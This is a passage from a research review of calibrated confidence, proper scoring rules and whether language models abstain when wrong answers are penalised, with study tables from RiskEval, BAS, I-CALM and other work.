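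Harris reports that Weber and Hilton's participants interpreted probability phrases as meaning higher probabilities when the event was severe, but that a 1996 study by Fischer and Jungermann found the opposite. He doesn't think either result shows that severity distorts people's beliefs about probability. The meaning of vague words changes with context. For example, people asked to take "a few" marbles take more from a fuller tray. Doctors also soften bad news, so a patient who hears "possibly" may suspect the doctor is being polite and assume a higher probability.

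Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, gave participants experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events felt. The ratings varied with context even when the number was the same. This is evidence about how readers interpret a forecast, and it doesn't give the forecaster a reason to change the number.

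### How people respond to a penalty

People can respond to a penalty for wrong answers without changing how confident they are. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) distinguishes judging how likely an answer is to be correct (monitoring) from deciding whether to give it (control). In the paper's model, penalties affect only control, by raising the confidence a person requires before answering.

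The model was tested on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and state their confidence, with no money at stake. In the second, they took the same test again but could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other.

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
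|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Average first-round confidence in those answers | 84% | 93% |
| Estimated threshold the students used | 61% | 84% |
| Threshold that maximises expected score | 50% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 44.6% | 39.1% |

The last two rows adjust for differences in the groups' first-round scores. The heavier penalty made the students more selective, which raised the accuracy of their answers but reduced the number they got right. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. The students had stated their confidence before anyone mentioned a penalty, so confidence stated without regard to the penalty was enough to support different decisions under different penalties.

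The students didn't adjust fully. Their threshold was 23 percentage points higher under the heavier penalty, compared with an ideal difference of 41, perhaps because they knew they would never have to pay a net loss, which made the penalty of ten less severe than it looked. The groups were also paid on different numbers of answers, with every answer counting towards the total in the high-penalty group but only a random 15 in the other.

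This experiment can't show whether penalties change confidence, because the students stated theirs before learning about the penalty. In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith varied the order of the two rounds, but the penalty was always one shekel.

The second experiment shows what happens when confidence is inaccurate, because it included deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students' confidence averaged 32% on these questions, but only 12% of their answers were correct. On ordinary questions, the figures were 31% and 28%. Their confidence on the deceptive questions was also a poor guide to which answers were right, yet they relied on it almost as heavily as on ordinary questions and applied about the same threshold. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, when confidence is unrelated to correctness,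 withholding the less confident answers loses correct ones without making the rest more accurate.

### Do severe outcomes raise probability estimates?

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether people's estimates of an outcome's probability depend on how bad the outcome is. Harris describes the experiments in detail in his thesis. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick from a yellow tree if she chose at random. Some participants read that the yellow trees' apples tasted sour, and others read that they were fatally poisonous. Everyone saw the same grids, so only the story differed between the groups.

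People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous, both in an analysis of 73 people and in two repetitions with 100 and 227. Judging from the published statistics, the difference was small, averaging about 3 to 5 percentage points.

Two further studies, which appear in the thesis but not in the journal article, found no such effect. Participants estimated the chance that a bomb from a failing plane would land on dry ground instead of in a river, and their estimates did not depend on whether the ground was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris suggests that the results differed because of control. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an underestimate might lead to her death, while an overestimate would only lead to an unnecessary precaution. Nobody could do anything about the bomb, so neither error had consequences.

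To test this explanation, the researchers told everyone in another study that the apples were poisonous. For 99 participants, the farmer was considering an electric fence and wanted the estimate to help him decide. For the other 93, he had no options left. Estimates were about 3 points higher when he could still act. In a final study, about debris falling from training aircraft, severity affected estimates when the air force could still choose another site but had no clear effect when it couldn't. The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, so this study supports the explanation less strongly.

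These results suggest that people raise their estimates slightly when someone may act on them and underestimating would be more harmful than overestimating. They don't show whether people should do this, or whether the participants' beliefs changed or only their reports. A language model doing the same would lower its confidence in its answer as the penalty rises. But a change of 3 points is much smaller than the penalty adjustment in the earlier table, where 80% becomes 29% at λ = 10. It is also close to the smallest change RiskEval could detect, so the flat averages there don't prove that models differ from people.

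Professional forecasters show a similar tendency. Liefgreen and colleagues gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical likelihood of an impact and asked them to choose a warning from a grid of likelihood and severity levels. The forecasters tended to choose a higher likelihood level for impacts they considered more severe, even though the grid had a separate scale for severity. The severity assigned by the researchers had a less consistent effect. In the pilot study, it had an effect in the Philippines but not Indonesia, and in the main study, it had one in Indonesia and Vietnam but not Malaysia or the Philippines.

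The participants in the main study also translated warnings back into percentages, and again tended to give higher figures for severe impacts at the same likelihood level. Severity can therefore inflate a probability twice, first when a forecaster chooses the warning and again when someone reads it. Few forecasters seem to have done this deliberately. When the researchers asked them to choose a strategy, 17% to 32% in each country preferred to raise the likelihood for severe impacts.

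Liefgreen and colleagues think perfectly calibrated forecasts would ideally ignore severity, but they defend some adjustment because real forecasts are imperfect and a missed warning can be fatal. This is a good argument if the warning level itself triggers the response, since raising the level is then the only way to get people to act. It is much weaker if the person deciding knows the costs and can set a threshold. The average score for answering, p(1 + λ) − λ, is linear in p, so when p is uncertain, only its average value affects the decision. Known overconfidence is a reason to correct a model's numbers, but the correction should be the same at every penalty λ.

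### When a flat number is a fault

A stated probability that does not change with the penalty for errors is a problem if it is inaccurate. On the hardest questions, some of the models tested in RiskEval came close to reporting 90% confidence in answers that were right 10% of the time. Such a number is wrong at every penalty, and lowering it only when the penalty is high would leave it wrong when the penalty is low.

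An accurate probability is a problem only if no later step accounts for the cost of being wrong. The model could account for it when deciding whether to answer, as could a program that filters the answers or a reader who knows the cost. If none of them does, risky answers get through regardless of that cost, as GPT-5-nano's did on GPQA even though its confidence was fairly well calibrated.

The abstract of the RiskEval paper rightly criticizes the models' decisions. Lowering stated confidence as the penalty for errors rises would be a poor remedy, because confidence that changes with the penalty can match the model's accuracy at only one penalty.

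## When is calibrated confidence that ignores cost good enough to act on?

A single calibrated probability works for any penalty λ if the user compares it with the threshold λ/(1 + λ). An answer with 92% confidence clears the 90% threshold at λ = 9 but not the 95% threshold at λ = 19. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) likewise recommends estimating a classifier's probabilities first, then computing the best decision from them and the costs.

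If the model is calibrated, 92% of the answers it gives with 92% confidence are correct, so accepting them gains points on average at λ = 9 and loses points at λ = 19, as the comparison implies. Someone who follows the rule therefore does at least as well, on average, as someone who accepts everything or rejects everything. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives the more general result that, whatever a user wants, acting on calibrated forecasts is never worse than acting on a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. *U-Calibration* (2023) shows that a weaker property than calibration is nearly as good, since any user's average shortfall still shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate.

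The guarantee only sets a floor, though. How far above it a user ends up depends on discrimination.

### Two calibrated models

Suppose Model A gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. Model B gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated and get 80 answers right. The table shows the total points a user would earn.

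| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Model A, using the threshold | Model B, using the threshold | Either model, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| 3 | 75% | +20 | +48 | +20 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | +30 | −100 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | −1,920 |

At λ = 9, the user rejects all of Model A's answers and scores 0. They accept the 60 answers Model B gives with 95% confidence, which earn 57 points and lose 27, for a total of +30. Accepting every answer from either model would score −100 (80 points earned, 180 lost). Model A's flat 80% confidence is therefore still useful, because the user can avoid that loss by rejecting everything, but they can't use it to pick out which answers to accept.

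Model B is better only when the penalty is between about 1.4 and 19. Below that range, the user accepts every answer from both models, and above it, even Model B's best answers are too risky to accept. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore be useful at one penalty and useless at a higher one.

### Adding up the thresholds

Users who face different penalties for errors have different confidence thresholds, so a fair overall score for confidence would account for all of these thresholds. Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that proper scoring rules already do this.

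The exact confidence figure matters to a user with threshold t only if it leads to the wrong choice. If all points are divided by 1 + λ, the user loses 1 − t by rejecting a correct answer and t by accepting a wrong one. A weighted sum of these losses over all possible thresholds is a proper scoring rule for any choice of weights. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a sum of this kind.

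The Brier score gives every threshold t the same weight, 2. If a model puts 80% on a wrong answer, every user with a threshold up to 0.8 accepts it and loses t. Adding up 2t over thresholds from 0 to 0.8 gives 0.8² = 0.64, which is the squared error. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) interprets the weights as expectations about future decisions. The Brier score suits someone who thinks all thresholds are equally likely and equally important, while the logarithmic score suits someone who expects the important decisions to depend on very high or very low probabilities.

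The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinitely bad because it gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold. A forecaster whose curve is lower throughout is better for every user. Model B's curve is never higher than Model A's, so no user has a reason to prefer Model A.

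### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, built a score for language models directly from the decision to answer or abstain. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) imagines users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user accepts the answer if its stated confidence s is at least their threshold t, gaining 1 point if it is correct and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Averaged over all users, the score for one answer is

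- s if the answer is correct,
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −0.81 at 80% and −3.62 at 99%. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p, so the score is proper. In Schervish's terms, its weight on each threshold is 1/(1 − t), which rises steeply near the top of the scale, so it penalises overconfidence far more than underconfidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model answers two questions and gets one right. It averages −2.45 if it gives both answers 99.9% confidence and almost exactly 0 if it gives both 0.1%, although the Brier and logarithmic scores are the same in the two cases.

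A model that abstains on every question scores 0, so a negative score means the imagined users would do better on average without the model. Wu and colleagues scored twelve models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition maths (AIME).

| Question set | Lowest and highest BAS | Models above 0 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
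| SimpleQA | −3.86 to −0.48 | 0 of 12 | 49% to 84% |
| MedQA | 0.39 to 0.76 | 12 of 12 | 3% to 14% |
| AIME | −6.52 to 0.57 | 5 of 12 | 6% to 85% |

Calibration appears to depend on the kind of question as well as the model. The open-weight model GPT-oss had a calibration error of 2.6% on MedQA and 58.5% on SimpleQA. A user could reasonably apply a threshold to its confidence on the medical exam questions, but would lose points by doing so on the factual ones. Most of the twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

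Calibration error also doesn't measure where on the confidence scale the mistakes fall. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy, discrimination and calibration error (the calibration errors were 68.1% and 68.8%), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 put more of its wrong answers close to 100%, where users with very high thresholds would accept them. When Wu and colleagues used graded examples to correct Llama 3.3's stated confidence, its calibration error fell to 1.5%, but its BAS rose only to 0.024. Assigning every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would give a BAS of about 0.020, so the corrected model was in roughly the same position as Model A.

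One weakness of BAS is that a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity. Wu and colleagues therefore cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the penalty to a score of −8.21. A cap of 99.9999% would make it −12.8, so the average scores of models that often report certainty depend partly on an arbitrary choice. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected the logarithmic score because it treats a wrong answer given with complete confidence as "an unforgivable sin". The problem arises in practice for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative scores for two common ways of getting an agent's confidence, because both assign nearly 100% confidence to failed attempts.

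### Why high penalties need precise numbers

At λ = 100, the threshold is 99.0%. An answer with a 99.5% chance of being correct scores about +0.5 points on average, while one with a 98% chance scores about −1. To be useful at this penalty, a model has to tell such answers apart and report different confidence levels for them.

Models rarely report confidence in fine steps. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, maths and common-misconception questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 reported 95, its most common value, on 42.1%.

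The confidence levels the models reported most often were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it reported 100% confidence, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those where it reported 95%. At λ = 9, a user who trusted GPT-5.2's 95% would accept those answers and lose an average of half a point on each. At λ = 100, a user who trusted the stated confidence would accept only answers given at 100%, and would lose an average of about 20 points on each one from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

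Correcting the figures for overconfidence wouldn't restore the lost detail. If a model states 95% confidence in each answer in a group, and half the answers have a 99.5% chance of being correct and half a 90.5% chance, the 95% is calibrated. At λ = 19, accepting the whole group earns nothing on average, but a user who could pick out the better half would earn an average of 0.9 points per answer accepted. At λ = 100, the better half would still be worth accepting, but the user sees only 95% and rejects it.

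Clustering also means that a small change in λ can reverse many decisions at once. If a model gives 95% confidence to two-fifths of its answers, a user accepts all of those answers at λ = 18 and rejects them all at λ = 20.

When Dai and Wang compared confidence scales, all seven models (the original six and an older Llama) separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100, after adjusting for accuracy. GPT-5.2's score on this measure, where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, rose from 0.92 to 0.95. But each step on the shorter scale is five percentage points wide, so at any penalty above 19 only the top mark is high enough to act on. On a scale restricted to 60–100, the models' reports crowded even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69.

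Such high confidence is also hard to verify. If a model is right on 99% of the answers in some group, testing 128 of them gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, too large to distinguish 99% from 98%. Grading must also be nearly flawless. The manual check by Meyer and colleagues found that automatic grading had marked three or four correct answers in every 100 as wrong, several times the 1% error rate that λ = 100 allows.

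### Applying the threshold to RiskEval's answers

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence in RiskEval after the fact, overriding the models' own decisions about whether to answer. The table gives the average scores at penalties (λ) of 10 or more. Because these scores are points divided by 1 + λ, a model that answered everything correctly would earn 0.091 at λ = 10 and 0.010 at λ = 100, while one that always abstained would earn 0.

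| Model | HLE, own decisions | HLE, threshold applied | GPQA, own decisions | GPQA, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 | −0.288 | −0.020 |
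| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 | −0.178 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | −0.862 | −0.295 | −0.590 | −0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

On HLE, the threshold raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below 0. With any of them, a user would have done better by ignoring the confidence figures and rejecting every answer.

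Much of the gain on HLE came from abstaining more. The threshold reversed about 81% of GPT-5-nano's decisions and left almost no answers, so its final score of −0.004 is close to the score for abstaining on every question. The threshold reversed the fewest decisions for Gemini-2.5-Flash (38%) and Qwen3-Next-Thinking (51%), which had the lowest final scores. Both had given very high confidence to many wrong answers, so even a threshold above 90% did not exclude them.

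GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on HLE barely changed with the penalty, but it was badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.841. With the threshold applied, the model scored −0.169 at high penalties and −0.232 over all penalties, so it must have done even worse at low penalties. Accurate confidence estimates would never lose points on average at any penalty. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates did less harm at high penalties because the threshold there was above most of them.

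Round numbers may have contributed to that. An answer with a stated confidence of exactly 90% passes at λ = 9 but fails at λ = 10, because the threshold rises to 90.9%. Llama-4-Maverick, used in both studies, reported exactly 90 on 35.6% of Dai and Wang's questions. If it did much the same in RiskEval, this small increase in the penalty would have switched a large share of its answers from accepted to rejected, whether or not they were correct.

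Results were better on GPQA, where most models were also better calibrated. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored between +0.22 and +0.39 with the threshold applied, each higher than with its own decisions. At high penalties, only three scored above 0. GPT-5-mini, with a calibration error of 0.089, reached +0.007 after the threshold reversed 84% of its decisions, so its confidence identified a few answers worth giving at these penalties. GPT-5-nano's calibration error was just as low, but it scored exactly 0 because nearly all its answers were rejected.

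Applying the threshold can also discard good answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5-nano was right about 97% of the time but reported only 81% confidence on average. It was the only model whose score fell when the threshold was applied, from 0.005 to 0.002 at high penalties. At λ = 10, an answer with a 97% chance of being right earns about 0.67 points on average before scaling, but the threshold rejected nearly all of the model's answers.

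## Do models decline more often when errors cost more?

Some models decline to answer more often when the penalty for errors is higher, but the increase is much smaller than it should be under the scoring rule. Rewording the instruction often has a larger effect on how often they decline than making the penalty far heavier.

Two studies seem at first to contradict each other. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 frontier models, the most capable of their time, barely responded to penalties. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a partial response in six models from 2024. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who devised BAS.) The table compares these two studies with four discussed earlier.

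| Study | Models | What the prompt states | How often the models declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RiskEval) | Ten from 2025 | Penalties of up to 100 | Rarely, at about the same rate throughout |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 frontier models | Penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 | Typically under 1% of questions |
| Wu and colleagues | Six from 2024 | Points for right, wrong and refused answers | More as errors cost more, but far from the best policy |
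| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% | More at higher thresholds, but too little at 75% and 90% |
| Zong and colleagues (I-CALM) | GPT-5 mini | Points for right, wrong and "I don't know" | 31% at penalties of both 1 and 100 |
| Moon | 12 versions of small open models | Thresholds from 50% to 99% | 24% at a threshold of 50%, 19% at 90% |

### Heavy penalties, hardly any abstention

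Mohamadi and colleagues told each model how many points a wrong answer would lose, allowed it to decline, and asked it to maximise its expected score. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the share of wrong answers barely changed, and the models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

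A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 0.1λ points, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. That is +0.8 at λ = 1 and +0.4 at λ = 5, so at those penalties answering everything beats declining everything, which scores 0. The average falls to −1.6 at λ = 25 and −9.1 at λ = 100, so at those penalties the model would do better to decline everything.

Models tuned for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others, and accuracy sometimes fell as the penalty rose. Because the pattern held across model sizes and families, Mohamadi and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards giving any answer over giving none. They then train models with the penalty built in.

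A model may rarely abstain because it ignores the penalty, or because it follows the rule but is overconfident in its answers. The number of abstentions alone can't show which explanation is right. RiskEval could tell the two apart for GPT-5-nano on GPQA only because it also recorded the model's confidence.

### When answering can't pay

Some payoffs avoid this problem by making confidence almost irrelevant. Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with four answer options and a fifth, N, for refusing. The prompt listed the points for each outcome and told the model to score as high as possible. In one setting, right answers and refusals both scored zero, and wrong answers lost a point. Answering could never score higher than refusing, however confident the model was. Yet on GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

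The models also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions even when a right answer earned a point and a wrong one carried no penalty. Under that rule, a blind guess would earn a quarter of a point on average. A simple bias towards answering would explain the first result but not these refusals. Perhaps the models' refusals depend more on how hard a question looks than on the scoring rule in the prompt.

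Zong and colleagues offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for each correct answer on PopQA and 40 points for each "I don't know". Even an answer certain to be correct would earn 39 points less than declining, so the model should have declined every question. Its published error rates imply that it answered about 43% of them.

This case is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because a model that put honesty ahead of points would behave in roughly the same way. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, so saying it to earn 40 points would have meant lying whenever it did know the answer. About 71% of the answers it gave were correct. Wu and colleagues' result is better evidence that models fail to apply the payoffs, because their models could decline with the letter N, without claiming ignorance.

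### Partial responses

Wu and colleagues' four main settings are less extreme. In two of them, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the other two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. The best policy in these last two is to answer every question, since a random guess is right 25% of the time and the threshold for answering is 20% or lower.

They compared a prompt that stated the payoffs with one that only asked the question. The table gives average scores across the six models, first without and then with the payoffs in the prompt. Each score is divided by the score for answering everything correctly.

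| Points (right, wrong) | Answer threshold | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −8 | 88.9% | −0.62 → −0.57 | −0.41 → −0.36 | −3.66 → −3.47 |
| 1, −4 | 80% | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.23 | −1.59 → −1.52 |
| 4, −1 | 20% | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| 8, −1 | 11.1% | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.41 → 0.40 |

At the heaviest penalty for wrong answers, every model scored higher on every question set when the prompt stated the payoffs, but the effect was tiny. On GPQA, the models could have matched the average gain by refusing about 5% of the questions at random, or just over 2% if they refused only questions they would have got wrong. Every model still scored below −2.5 on GPQA, while refusing every question would have scored 0.

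Even this gain may not be due to the size of the penalty, because only the prompt with payoffs gave models the option to refuse. The refusal rates show the effect of the penalty itself. According to Moon's summary of the study, they rose with the penalty, but not by enough to maximise the score.

Kalai and colleagues found a much larger effect in newer models. In February 2026 they gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, then added their scoring rule, which states a threshold and gives matching credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

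The scores below are for a penalty of 1, which is equivalent to a 50% threshold. The prompts for the first two columns contained no scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Score, no rule | Score, 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

At this penalty, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 must therefore have got about 30% of the questions wrong and declined about 33% before it was told about points, whereas Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 1%. Stating the threshold raised Grok 4's score by 0.20. Unless Grok 4 also got more questions right, it must have replaced wrong answers with abstentions on at least a fifth of the questions. This is a real change in behaviour, unlike the near-zero abstention that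 Mohamadi and colleagues saw.

The models didn't decline often enough at the 75% and 90% thresholds. All four scored below zero, which is what they would have earned by always abstaining. At the 75% threshold, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right when told to answer all of them, so it could have broken even at this threshold by declining about 5% of the questions, if those were all ones it would have got wrong.

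The models also gave answers that a second attempt would have contradicted, and they could have used this inconsistency as evidence of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two replies inconsistent. At the 50% threshold, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Scores also rose at the higher thresholds.

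GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, still guessed often. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy any model had reached on the test. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining. It therefore got roughly 38% of all questions wrong and declined 5%. If a correct answer earned one point, its total score would be negative at any penalty above about 1.5 points per wrong answer.

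These AA-Omniscience figures show how readily GPT-5.5 guesses, but a single hallucination rate can't show whether it would guess less if errors were penalized more heavily. Testing that would require telling the model the penalty and varying it.

### Penalising errors or rewarding "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues varied the penalty and the reward for abstaining separately, which allows a closer look at what models respond to. If "I don't know" earns γ points, answering pays when p(1 + λ) − λ is at least γ, so the answer threshold becomes

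(λ + γ) / (1 + λ).

Different payoffs can therefore produce the same threshold. A model that applied the rule would decline more often as the threshold rose, and equally often under payoffs with the same threshold. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA without the honesty principles of the full I-CALM prompt. A correct answer always earned 1 point.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Reward for "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Questions declined |
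|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated | 0% | 12.2% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 23.3% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 23.6% |
| 1 | None stated | 50% | 15.2% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 31.2% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 31.1% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 35.2% |

With more than 14,000 questions, sampling error is under one percentage point, so most of these differences are real. How often the model declined doesn't follow the threshold very well. It declined 15.2% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but 23.3% at a threshold of 20%, where it had less reason to decline. At both 60% and 80%, it declined about five percentage points more often when the prompt included a penalty, although the best decision was the same either way.

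Offering any reward for "I don't know" had the biggest effect on how often models declined. A reward of 0.2 raised the share of questions declined by 11 percentage points with no penalty for errors and by 16 with a penalty of 1. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 added only 3 or 4 points, although without a penalty this raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 20% to 80%. A penalty of 1 added 3 points without a reward and between 5 and 9 with one.

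Larger penalties did not make the model decline any more often. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100 and kept the reward at 0.4, the threshold for answering rose from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of questions declined fell slightly, from 31.1% to 30.6%. Since 42.5% of the answers were wrong, the model would have lost an average of about 42 points per answer at the penalty of 100.

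Zong and colleagues conclude that selective answering is far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the penalty, which is true in their most extreme test. Raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 in that test increased the share of questions declined from 31% to about 57%. Over the ordinary range, Moon's reading of the same results fits better. In that reading, whether the prompt includes a reward for abstaining matters more than the size of the reward.

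GPT-4o mini responded even less to the amounts. It declined 32.2% of the questions when the prompt included a penalty of 1 and no reward, and about 38% to 39% when the prompt included any of the four rewards. When there was a reward, adding the penalty changed the share by at most 3 percentage points.

### Naming the reply

A prompt can also make a model more likely to abstain without changing the score for abstaining. Moon tested this by adding one line to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The line told the model to reply "with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Moon's main set of models is three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers have made every stage public. The 500 questions in this comparison ask for short facts, so the models either know the answer or have to guess.

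| Models | Abstention line | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 versions | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

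At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention in the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, so the models declined slightly less often as the rule became stricter.

Without the line, abstention started at 24% and didn't rise. It also stayed flat with the line, but that might be because it started at 93% and had little room to rise. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room in both conditions, and with the line their abstention rose by only about 3 points.

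The extra line names a reply for abstaining and rules out longer, hedged replies. Moon's results with other wordings suggest that naming the reply matters more. With a 75% threshold, an instruction to be brief reduced average abstention to 9%. A sentence permitting abstention, without any threshold, raised it to 55%. Average abstention was 24% when the same rule was stated as a point penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the original rule. All these wordings except the permission sentence call for the same decisions, yet their results differ by far more than the results for thresholds of 50% and 90%.

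Zong and colleagues saw equally large effects without offering points, just by telling models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. When asked only for an answer, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the PopQA questions and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 96%. Adding the instruction reduced these figures to 29% and 0.2%.

Asking for a confidence figure made GPT-5 mini decline less often. It answered 56% of the questions with the full I-CALM prompt, but only 25% when Zong and colleagues removed the request for confidence. Without that request, the model withheld many correct answers. An experiment that measures stated confidence may therefore also change how often the model declines.

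Instructions can also nearly eliminate abstention. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues didn't mention scoring, but only 1.5% when they told it that only correct answers would earn credit. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. Assuming that its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the newly attempted questions right, so it had been sensible to decline them before. Under the new rule, it was right to guess because wrong answers weren't penalized.

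GPT-5-mini was also tested in RiskEval, where models rarely abstained even at a penalty of 100. It can decline, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the RiskEval result. RiskEval's test-taking prompt may have encouraged guessing, as Kalai and colleagues did by announcing that answers would be scored on accuracy. But the two studies also used different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

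Moon cites two more studies from 2026 with similar findings. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty, and Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true-or-false questions.

### The same question at two thresholds

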